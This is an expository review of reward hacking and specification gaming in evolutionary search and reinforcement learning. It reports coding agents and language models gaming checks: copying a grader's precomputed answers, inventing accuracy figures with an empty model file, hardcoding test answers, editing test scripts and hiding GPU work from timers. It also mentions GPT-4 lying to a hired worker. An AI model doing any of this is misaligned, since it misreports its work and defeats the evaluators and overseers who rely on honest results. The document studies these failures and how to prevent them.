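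Agents trained with policy gradients have also exploited weak contact physics. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used PPO to train two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. According to Dharna and colleagues, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, which was possible because the control mechanism let an agent apply a force to itself whether or not it was on the ground.

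In the video game NERO, players train robot soldiers whose neural networks evolve during play. Players place walls around the robots to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls. Lehman and colleagues trace this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine, which the developers had to deal with before the robots would walk around the walls.

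### Numbers too large for the program

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control programs for a system that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program adjusts the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect programs almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator.

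The programs created forces too large for the computer to store. The stored number rolled over, sometimes to zero, and the simulator then calculated that the landing put no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, which earned a perfect score. Similarly, a 16-bit counter can hold values only up to 65,535 and returns to zero if a program adds one more. Lehman and colleagues call the fault a floating-point overflow, but the standard floating-point format turns an oversized number into infinity. Rolling over is typical of whole-number formats, so the exact fault remains unclear.

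Feldt's programs probably found the exploit quickly because it required a huge force and no precise timing. A policy-gradient agent with the same range of pressures might have found it just as fast.

The tic-tac-toe program that crashed its opponents also relied on very large numbers. Its designers evolved the network with a method called SANE and gave it exponential output units, which turn a signal of 10 into about 22,000 and a signal of 20 into about 485 million. An opponent that stored every square of a board 22,000 squares wide and high would need room for about 485 million squares, more than an ordinary computer of 1997 could hold in memory. The output units made the crash easy to reach, and a network that could name only nearby squares would never have caused it under any training method.

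### Handovers and faulty checks

In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, the flaw was in the connection between the training program and the game. The game's built-in AI, which also commanded the opposing army, took command of units that left the controlled area. Leaving was much easier to learn than fighting well, which takes coordination. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives concentrating fire on one enemy at a time as an example of this coordination.

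Jakob Foerster describes the exploit without naming the algorithm that trained the units. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applies several methods to the benchmark, including QMIX, which is value-based like DQN. The case is therefore evidence about reinforcement learning but not necessarily about policy gradients.

StarCraft's built-in AI also helps the units that the agents control, by making idle ones return fire automatically when an enemy attacks them. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) describes limiting the AI's influence so that the agents would have to explore tactics for themselves.

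Agents in the same benchmark exploited a badly specified reward. They earned reward for reducing an enemy's health or shields, but units of the Protoss faction regenerate their shields. The agents repeatedly shot down the shields and let them recover instead of killing the units. This loop used the game's normal rules, unlike the handover to the built-in AI.

A bug in Minecraft let an agent earn rewards for items it hadn't made. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory. The player can't use it, but the reward program still counted it as obtained. Baker and another team at OpenAI found this bug while training an agent that had first learned from videos of human players. They trained it further with phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO, and it learned to collect these phantom items. It then lacked the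 real crafting table it needed to make better tools.

A version of the agent pretrained only on the first few minutes of human games did not fall into this trap. The researchers suspect that it was already better at gathering materials and making basic tools, skills that lead to larger rewards later. This fits the earlier calculation in which a policy gradient loses a rare exploit because it first improves at the intended task, although here the skill came from human play.

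Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The Oracle lives several levels down, but the agent stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold. This made it hallucinate, so the monsters on its screen kept changing appearance. The environment used the screen to check whether the agent had reached the Oracle, so it counted the task as complete when a monster next to the agent happened to look like the Oracle.

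The agent succeeded in 40 percent of attempts by this route. Earlier algorithms had not found the route in the same environment. Klissarov's team had added rewards based on a language model's estimates of progress, and they suspect these rewards helped the agent explore more deeply. Dharna and colleagues identify the training method only as reinforcement learning. The case suggests that exploration aids can change which exploits an agent finds, as they changed the number of bugs found in commercial games.

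### A circuit that became a radio

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. Their evolutionary algorithm used programmable switches to connect transistors on a physical board in different ways. They deliberately left out capacitors, which normally help set a circuit's rhythm. They rewarded any measurable output, a frequency close to 25,000 cycles per second, and a steady rhythm.

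One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was acting as a radio receiver, using the metal tracks on the board as an antenna and amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency, and some of the radio signals were stable for that long. A longer sample might have exposed the problem, and shielding the board would have removed the signals.

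Adrian Thompson's evolved circuits also depended on their surroundings, but they did the intended job. Over 5,000 generations, he evolved the connections on a reprogrammable chip until it could tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. The circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled elements that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because of subtle electromagnetic effects between them. Lehman and colleagues include the circuit among the valid solutions.

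### The key in Montezuma's Revenge

The policy-gradient case that looks most like Q\*bert seems not to involve a bug, although the researchers described one. OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018) describes an agent that scored 74,500 points after training with PPO. In the notes to *atari-reset*, the project's code, the researchers wrote that the agent had learned to exploit "a flaw in the emulator" that made a key reappear, which had not happened in the human game from which the agent learned.

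The researchers later changed this explanation. In December 2018, Salimans and Chen wrote in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* that the key comes back after enough time has passed, which they called "a feature of the game that was unknown to us". Tim Salimans had also led OpenAI's work on evolution strategies. The later explanation is better because it gives a specific cause and does not mention an emulator flaw. Archived copies of *atari-reset* still contain the earlier claim.

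The recorded human game made it much easier for PPO to reach the part where the key matters. At first, every training episode began near the end of the recording. Once at least 20 percent of the agent's attempts matched or beat the human's score from that point, the program moved the start a little earlier, and it repeated this until the agent could play from the beginning.

Like Go-Explore's saved games, these later starts let an agent learn a long sequence in far fewer steps. In a toy problem from Salimans and Chen, where one of two choices at each step sends the agent back to the start, learning *N* correct choices takes roughly *N*² steps instead of about 2^*N*. OpenAI's original post had claimed that the number of steps would grow only in proportion to *N*.

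Training on Montezuma's Revenge still took about 50 billion frames, 50 times as many as Such and colleagues used for their genetic algorithm on each Atari game. The agent found something its trainers did not know about, but it had a human route to follow. This kind of training gives an agent many chances to try variations on that route, but is less likely to reveal a bug that requires a completely different way of playing.

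### What collected anecdotes can show

Neither of the two large collections can show which method exploits bugs more often. Lehman and colleagues sent their call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution and chose 32 of the 90 submissions, so they did not look for stories about policy gradients. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 from scientists' new first-hand accounts and the rest from published papers, interviews and other public descriptions. Neither team counted the runs that found no exploit.

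The number of anecdotes about a method depends on more than how often it exploits bugs. It can be written roughly as

$$\text{anecdotes}=N\times r\times d\times c$$

where *N* is the number of training runs, *r* is the share that exploit a bug, *d* is the chance that someone notices, and *c* is the chance that the story then reaches the collection. If two methods exploit bugs equally often but researchers using one are ten times as likely to submit their stories, that method will have about ten times as many anecdotes.

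The chance of noticing an exploit also varies a great deal. Feldt became suspicious because his programs were too good too soon. Foerster's team discovered the StarCraft exploit only by watching the play. David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen discovered a bug because evolution took five times as long as before to train a simulated robot arm. The bug had disabled the arm's main motor, and the arm had evolved to turn by whipping its elbow around. An exploit that raises the score slightly and doesn't look odd could easily go unnoticed.

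Researchers who notice a bug often fix it and leave it out of the paper. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying people who work with digital evolution about how often their results surprise them. This would help show how common such cases are, but it would still rely on memory. An automatic check would be more reliable for some bugs. For example, a simulator could record every run in which a creature gains more energy than its muscles supply, whatever method trained the creature.

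The newer collection is also a poor sample of reinforcement learning, and an even poorer one of policy gradients. Its section on environmental weaknesses has six anecdotes. Two of them, the evolved radio and the exploit in the learned model of Doom, come from evolutionary methods. The humanoid that slid on its hips came from PPGA, which combines policy gradients with an evolution strategy. In another anecdote, GPT-4 lied to a hired worker during a safety test to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The other two involve the StarCraft units, whose algorithm is uncertain, and the hide-and-seek agents, which learned with PPO.

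Dharna and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms "routinely discover similar exploits", and that reward hacking is not specific to one kind of optimization. The cases support the second claim, since one clear example from each method is enough. "Routinely" is harder to justify without counts. They base the first claim on the hip-sliding humanoid and the elbow-walking robot, but both of those searches kept an archive of different gaits. The contact-physics exploits found by Cheney's robots and the hide-and-seek agents are better evidence, because PPO, which trained the hide-and-seek agents, found its exploit without an archive or an evolutionary component.

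### Bodies and circuits as well as controllers

Researchers have often let evolution change more of the system, which is one reason to expect a real difference between the two methods. The table shows what each search could alter in the main cases.

| Case | What the search could change | Flaw or unintended opening | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sims's swimmers and jumpers | Body and controller | Integration errors, collision bug | Evolutionary algorithm |
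| Cheney's soft robots | Body | Time step that depended on body size | Evolutionary algorithm |
| Feldt's aircraft brake | Control program | Force too large to store | Evolutionary algorithm |
| NERO's robots | Controller | Bug in the game engine | Neuroevolution |
| Tic-tac-toe player | Choice of moves | Opponents' unlimited use of memory | SANE neuroevolution |
| Evolved radio | Circuit | Radio signals from nearby computers | Evolutionary algorithm |
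| StarCraft units | Controllers | Handover to the built-in AI | Reinforcement learning, algorithm uncertain |
| Hide-and-seek agents | Controllers | Weak contact physics, force without footing | PPO |
| Minecraft agent | Controller | Phantom items that earned reward | Phasic policy gradient |
| NetHack agent | Controller | Check fooled by hallucinations | Reinforcement learning, algorithm uncertain |
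| Montezuma's Revenge agent | Controller | No confirmed bug; the key reappears with time | PPO |

Cheney's exploit required control over the robot's body, because the simulator set the time step from the number of cells. A PPO agent moving a robot with a fixed body could not have changed the time step. The radio similarly required the ability to rewire the board. Sims's case is less clear, because a controller could twitch the parts of a fixed body, but evolution could also produce small parts that were easy to twitch.

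Evolution's greater freedom over design explains some of its record, but not all of it. Evolution could change only the behavior of Feldt's programs, NERO's robots, the tic-tac-toe player and the network that found the Q\*bert bugs, yet it still exploited bugs in each case.

A search that can change a creature's design also has more ways to exploit a badly chosen score. Peter Krcah tried to breed simulated creatures that jumped by rewarding the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some scored well by growing into tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Other creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole and toppled over, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air. Some of them improved the jumping score almost tenfold this way.

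Evolutionary searches that produce designs without a controller have opportunities that an agent controlling only a robot lacks, and their results have been equally strange. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two solutions from an earlier method, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point, because the physicists' energy model didn't prevent it. After they corrected the model, the next search found a way to break another physical law.

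Evolution is convenient for such problems because it needs only a score for each candidate, whether the candidate is a network, a body or a circuit. But policy-gradient methods can also search over designs. A program could draw a body *m* from a probability distribution with parameters φ, run an episode with it and apply the REINFORCE update to the distribution:

$$\Delta\phi=\alpha\,(R-b)\,\nabla_\phi\log q_\phi(m)$$

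Here *q* is the probability of drawing that body, and *R* and *b* are still the return and baseline. The number of cells can still be a whole number, because only its probability needs to change smoothly. A separate update could train the controller at the same time.

This is harder in practice when bodies have different numbers of joints and sensors, since one controller may have to work with all of them. A genetic algorithm can copy each body together with a controller that already suits it. The program would also draw the body once and keep it for the whole episode, so exploring bodies would be more like adding parameter noise than action noise.

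Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning finds similar exploits when it can change the body. Dharna and colleagues report that when David Ha used it in a two-dimensional physics simulation in 2019, it produced body-shape exploits closely related to Sims's falling creatures. They do not name the algorithm, so this may not be evidence about policy gradients. Researchers could test this more directly in Cheney's original simulator by running evolution and PPO with fixed bodies, then letting both methods change the number of cells. If robots shrank under both methods, the ability to change the body would explain this exploit better than the choice of method.

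## Programs evolved by language models and models trained by reinforcement learning

Random changes to a network rarely produce an exploit that needs several unusual steps in the right order. A language model can write such an exploit on its first attempt because it has learned from large amounts of code, including tests and the mistakes programmers make in them. Researchers use language models both in evolutionary search over programs, where the model writes the mutations, and in reinforcement learning (RL), where the model is the policy and training changes its weights.

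### Program repair before language models

Evolved programs exploited flawed software tests long before language models could write useful code. GenProg, a system introduced in 2009, tries to repair a faulty program by deleting, copying and swapping its statements and keeping the variants that pass the most tests. Lehman and colleagues report that when the tests for a sorting program checked only whether the output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. They also report that when another evaluator limited the processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

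In the third exploit, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files when it ran. With the files missing, the evaluator gave perfect scores to that program and every other program, so the others benefited without copying its code. Counting only the first program's descendants would have missed most of the exploit's effect.

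Unlike GenProg, which rearranges statements without information about how its tests work, a language model can write new code and, if it has access to the files around a task, can look for a shortcut first. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's model o3 had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log. The honest solution takes about eight steps. In two steps, o3 listed the files in the task's folder, found precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them. The run was a test and not part of o3's training, so o3 had not learned this particular shortcut through reward.

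### One cycle of each method

*LLM program search* is evolutionary search in which a language model mutates programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. The best-known system, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, improved matrix multiplication algorithms. According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), nobody had improved these algorithms for over 50 years. OpenEvolve is an open-source program that works similarly.

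*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a full OpenEvolve cycle. OpenEvolve first draws a parent program from an archive, favouring high-scoring and recent programs. It sends a language model the parent's code and three to five other archived programs, and prompts it to edit the parent. It then applies the edit and passes the new program to an evaluator, which checks that the code runs, tests it on a small sample of a benchmark, and gives it a larger test if it does well enough.

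The archive is a version of MAP-Elites that keeps the best program in each cell. A program's cell depends on the length of its code and how much the code differs from other programs. Several archives, known as islands, evolve side by side and occasionally exchange programs. The language model's weights don't change.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used RL to train a language model to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on a graphics processor. In each cycle, the model receives a kernel and writes a group of new versions. A test program compares each version's output with the original's on 1,000 random inputs and measures its running time. A correct version's reward is the original's running time divided by its own, so one that runs twice as fast gets 2. GRPO then uses the rewards to update the model's weights.

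Ordinary GRPO does not reuse the programs after the update, but CUDA-L1 stores successful ones in a database and puts two of them, with their scores, into each later prompt. It is a hybrid because an exploit can influence later programs through both the weights and the examples in the prompt.

### A policy that kept everything

Poudel and colleagues evolved programs to shrink the key-value (KV) cache, the memory in which a language model stores information about every token of its prompt. Each program ranked the tokens by importance and returned the ones to keep. Its score came from RULER, a benchmark that tests how well a model uses long prompts. The final tests used 88 percent compression, so a program could keep only about 490 of 4,096 tokens.

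Two of four runs produced programs that scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for the model with its full cache. Both programs kept every token. The original code rearranged the tokens' index numbers so that the *k* most important came last, then took the last *k*. An edit had removed the second step, five characters of code, so the program returned the whole list. The evaluator didn't check how many tokens came back. When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing characters, the scores fell to 68.2 and 27.0.

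This exploit doesn't require understanding the evaluator, and a programmer could easily leave out a step like this by mistake. Blind mutation could have found it too. A program of 3,000 characters offers about 30,000 ways to delete up to ten consecutive characters, and one of them removes exactly these five. The language model needed fewer than 500 edits in each of the two runs, probably because most of its edits leave the code working. Selection then favored the exploit, because no legitimate program could match the score of one that discarded nothing.

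The archive probably offered little protection against the exploit. Removing five characters barely changes a program's length or its similarity to other programs, so the exploit would usually fall into the same cell as its legitimate parent and replace it. Cells defined by the number of tokens kept would have separated the two. The low score of 27.0 also suggests that the program's ranking of tokens got worse. Once a program keeps every token, the ranking no longer affects the score, so later edits can damage it without lowering the score.

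The same exploit appeared in a longer run, after Poudel and colleagues had redesigned the starting program and marked the scoring formula as the only part the language model should edit. At edit 1,073, the search found a program that didn't use the exploit and scored 90.7, close to the score of the best policy they had found by other means. By edit 1,264, the best program came from a different line of descent and scored 95.6. The edit that produced it had removed the same five characters, this time from code outside the marked region.

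The markers were only comments. OpenEvolve's standard prompt did not mention them, and the code that applied the edits did not reject changes outside them. Poudel and colleagues were able to report the legitimate program from edit 1,073 only because they noticed the suspicious score and went back through the records. They fixed the problem by making the evaluator count the returned tokens and reject any program that exceeded the limit, whatever its score.

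### Hacks as parents

In the KV-cache runs, the exploit could not score higher than a full cache. Some evaluators have flaws that let a program get almost any score, and one such program can be chosen as the parent of most new programs. Ishibashi and colleagues studied this problem with Vesper, which replaces the single request for an edit with a coding agent that has its own copy of the code and can run tests and fix errors before it submits a program.

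The task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The best human result was 2.634, and AlphaEvolve had reached 2.6358. The circles' combined area cannot exceed the area of the square, which sets an upper limit on the score:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26}r_i\;\le\;\sqrt{26\sum_{i=1}^{26}r_i^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}}\;\approx\;2.88$$

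With GPT-5.2-Codex as the agent's model and no filter, Vesper reported best scores above 10 billion.

Its selection rule strongly favoured such a program. Each island held at most five programs, and 70 percent of parents came from the top 20 percent by score. The top 20 percent of a full island is one program, so an exploit with the top score would be the parent of about 70 percent of the new programs there. Every 50 programs, the system copied the best ones to neighbouring islands. If each exchange moved at least one program, the exploit could reach all five islands within 200 programs, well before the end of a run.

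Vesper's filter is a second agent that reads each scored program and keeps any that exploit the evaluator out of the parent pool. The table compares runs with and without the filter. Some agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. Each setting had two runs. For the unfiltered runs, Ishibashi and colleagues reported the best score after excluding those above 3.

| Model | Database | Programs rejected as hacks | Best score with filter | Best valid score without filter |
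|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Exploits can be common when a language model writes the programs, as the rejection rates show. At a rate of 7.8 percent, the chance that the first 50 programs include at least one exploit is about 98 percent. That chance would be 0.05 percent if the rate were one in 100,000, which would be unremarkable for random mutation.

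The filter did not lead to better solutions. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it helped the larger model, but without the database, the best valid scores with and without the filter are identical to five decimal places, and with the database, the filtered run did worse. They argue that a dominant hack can make the rest of a search meaningless. That may be right, but these runs may have found their best solutions before a hack became dominant. GPT-5.2-Codex reached AlphaEvolve's level after using about a tenth of its token budget, so a hack that became dominant later would have had little effect on its best score.

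They also conclude, based on two models, that more capable models produce more hacks. The way an agent works seems to matter as well. The same GPT-5.2-Codex wrote 1,510 programs in OpenEvolve, which prompts the model with single requests. The highest raw score was 2.54, so none of the programs used the exploit that produced impossible scores. In Vesper, the model could explore the files and run code before submitting, which gave it more chances to notice a flaw.

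A limit of 3 catches only blatant exploits. Vesper's best score beats AlphaEvolve's by about 0.0002. If an evaluator tolerated overlaps of 0.00002 between neighbouring circles, a program could gain about 0.0002 by slightly enlarging every circle in AlphaEvolve's arrangement. Rounding errors of this kind would be hard to distinguish from real progress without an exact check of the geometry.

### GPU kernels under both methods

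GPU kernels offer the closest comparison between program search and RL, because researchers have used both to write kernels and reported exploits from both. The Japanese company Sakana AI used evolutionary search in its AI CUDA Engineer, which writes kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors. The system used existing language models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Sakana claimed its kernels were 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library (Import AI, 2025).

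Some of those kernels were bogus. After outsiders failed to reproduce the speedups, Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that evolution combined with language models "can also find ways to trick the verification sandbox".

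CUDA-L1's main exploit targeted the timer. A graphics processor takes its work from queues called streams. The benchmark measured the time between a start mark and an end mark in the main stream. The model learned to write kernels that put the real work in additional streams, so the main stream reached the end mark while the calculation was still running.

In their first version, Li and colleagues found this exploit in 82 of 250 kernels, and the reported overall speedup was 18 times. If that figure is an average over all 250, and the other kernels averaged between one and three times the original speed, the 82 must have appeared about 50 times faster on average. They changed the timer to wait for every stream before recording the end time. The average speedup in their final results was 3.12 times.

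The model also learned to shrink the calculation and to reuse stored results when a new input had the same memory address as an old one. GitHub users spotted another exploit, in which the kernel returned an object that delayed the calculation until the correctness check read the result, after the timer had stopped.

Extra streams, stored results and delayed calculation are legitimate ways to make programs faster. A language model that knows about GPU programming is therefore likely to try them under either method, even if it doesn't know how the timer works. When one of them happens to make the timer record too short a time, program search copies the kernel that contains it, while RL makes the model more likely to write similar kernels.

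To reduce exploits, Li and colleagues had another model inspect any large jump in reward. They also normalized the rewards and clipped them to within 1.5 standard deviations of the average. This limit may do little against a lone exploit, because GRPO then normalizes the rewards again within each group. If one of eight versions is an exploit and the other seven run equally fast, the exploit still gets an advantage of about 2.6, however tight the limit.

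CUDA-L1 directly compares the two methods on the same 250 tasks, but only on speedup. The evolutionary runs used models with fixed weights, and each prompt included up to four earlier high-scoring kernels.

| Method | Average speedup | Kernels improved, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search with DeepSeek-V3 | 1.32 | 113 |
| Evolutionary search with OpenAI o1 | 1.35 | 158 |
| Evolutionary search with DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 162 |
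| CUDA-L1 with ordinary GRPO | 2.41 | 207 |
| CUDA-L1 with earlier kernels in the prompt | 3.12 | 226 |

Li and colleagues report no count of exploits for the evolutionary runs, so the 82 cases under RL cannot be compared with a figure for evolution. A fair test would start both methods from the same model, let each try the same number of kernels against the original timer, and then retime every kernel with the repaired timer.

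*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a similar check. It covers thousands of attempts by coding agents to improve GPU kernels and algorithms, and evaluates their code on a separate set of realistic tasks. However, it compares three frontier models and five agent configurations rather than comparing evolutionary search with RL.

### Exploits in the weights

The two methods differ most clearly after researchers discover an exploit, because RL has changed the model and program search has not. Suppose a language model writes a certain exploit in 1 percent of its programs. If program search copies the exploit until it fills the archive, the researchers can delete the archive, repair the evaluator and start again, and the model will still write the exploit 1 percent of the time. If RL has raised the rate to 14 percent, deleting the programs won't lower it. The researchers have to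 train the tendency away or return to weights saved before the rate rose, and returning to those weights also discards whatever the model has learned since.

Reward hacking learned on one task can also carry over to others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers trained models on a coding version of the Countdown number puzzle that lets a program override its own verifier. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, before training, after fine-tuning on example solutions, and after RL. The rate of reward hacking on HumanEval rose for all three models tested. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3 percent after fine-tuning and 17 percent after RL.

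The models learned to override the verifier on the puzzle, but on HumanEval they wrote the answers to the visible tests directly into their programs. This suggests that training had strengthened a general tendency to satisfy the test instead of solving the problem. A kernel that hides its work in another stream can't generalize in this way, because its code stays the same wherever it runs.

Fine-tuning on examples of exploits, like RL, can give a model this tendency. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two models trained this way, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B. When asked to look for exploits, both found about 35 percent of 13 types absent from the examples. Without the request, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about a quarter of cases, but Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5 percent. Programs from an evolutionary search could have the same effect if a developer trained a model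 on them without removing the exploits.

Where an exploit remains therefore depends on what the search changes, which doesn't exactly match the division between evolution and RL. The evolution strategy that Qiu and colleagues applied to language models also changes the weights, so any exploit it reinforced would remain in them, as it would with RL.

Thaman compares two DeepSeek models that share the same architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went directly to RL. Both worked as agents on tasks such as analysing logs and repairing damaged files. The exploit rate was 0.6 percent for V3 (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6 percent) and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero (10.0 to 18.5 percent).

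In one task, R1-Zero had to build a machine-learning model and report its accuracy. It read the script that checked submissions and saw that the script never loaded the model. It then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

The intervals correspond to about 2 exploits in 275 scored attempts for V3 and 38 in 275 for R1-Zero. Two exploits can produce nonzero rates on at most two of the four task types, but Thaman reports rates of 0.4 to 0.8 percent for V3 on all four, so those rates can't come from simple counts in that sample. This discrepancy is much too small to explain the overall gap between the two models, and R1-Zero's rate was at least 12 percent on every type.

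Whether RL caused the gap is less clear. V3 was also trained on example answers, while R1-Zero was not, and that training may discourage exploits. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat any finding from a single model family as specific to that family, a limit that also applies to this comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of zero on the same tasks, although they were also trained with RL. The behavior that the rewards encouraged and the model's other training may matter more than whether it was trained with RL.

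Several findings suggest that the effects of reward hacking can extend beyond cheating on tests. Thaman summarizes a 2025 Anthropic study of the RL environments the company uses to train its own models. A model that learned to hack rewards on coding tasks in those environments also behaved worse in some unrelated evaluations, where some of its actions resembled sabotage. Certain countermeasures reduced these effects.

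*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a similar experiment in which a model called Hacker-Opus learned to hack rewards. The version it was trained from never carried out an unauthorized cyberattack, and the researchers consider reward hacking a plausible cause of the misalignment behind later incidents. Anthropic has written that reward hacking in RL becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that the company is fixing or removing training environments that reward misaligned behaviour.

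### Exploits found at run time

A trained agent can also discover a bug while working on a single task, with no search or training under way, as o3 did when it copied the grader's answers. The agent finds the exploit by reading files and running code, without any selection process, and neither its weights nor any archive changes as a result.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how often this happens in programming. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and left the testing script and most of the test cases in a folder where the agents could read and edit them. An agent could pass by writing the expected answers into its program or by changing the tests. Nine of the problems had flawed tests, such as ones that accepted only one of several correct answers.

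In the table, reward hacking includes hardcoded answers and changes to the tests. A heuristic solution works for many of the test cases but does not solve the general problem.

| Agent | Hacking, 145 clear problems | Heuristic solutions, clear problems | Hacking, 9 flawed problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 44.4% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 20.7% | 33.3% |
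| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 0% | 22.2% |

The last column covers only four, three and two problems, but every agent's result there differs greatly from its result on the clear problems. Agents seem to cheat much more when an honest solution can't pass. Anthropic has added a related case to its pre-release tests, a computer-security exercise with no permitted solution.

Some of the exploits in EvilGenie would not have increased the reward in training. Claude sometimes hardcoded only a few of the answers and still failed the visible tests. In its one hack on a clear problem, Gemini changed the testing script, although its program was correct and would have passed the original script. Score-based selection within the task can't explain these choices, so they must have come from the agent's earlier training or its reasoning at the time.

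Gabor and colleagues also hid some test cases from the agents, but these caught cheating imperfectly. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed the hidden tests, and some honest programs failed them because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. A language model that read the finished programs did better. On the clear problems, GPT-5 caught every known case of cheating and wrongly flagged one honest solution.

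Gabor and colleagues tested newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with a common set of tools and found no significant overall trend in hacking over time. Anthropic's reasoning models hacked less as they became more capable, but the problems stayed the same, so the more capable models may still hack on harder tasks. Thaman's results support that possibility. When the tasks required more work but the available exploits stayed the same, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 0 to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9 to 22.3 percent for R1-Zero.

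Fixing the environment can reduce exploits even when the model's tendencies stay the same. After Thaman restricted access to the grader's files, protected the scoring code and made the checks stricter, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks completed hardly changed. NIST, the US standards agency, also advises evaluators to look for loopholes in their tasks, partly because models may have had chances to learn reward hacking during training.

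A single exploit at run time can't show whether RL taught the model to look for it. Researchers can test this by running versions of the model saved before and after RL on the same flawed tasks, as Countdown-Code did with HumanEval. If both versions exploit the flaw equally often, the cause is the model's earlier training or the task itself.
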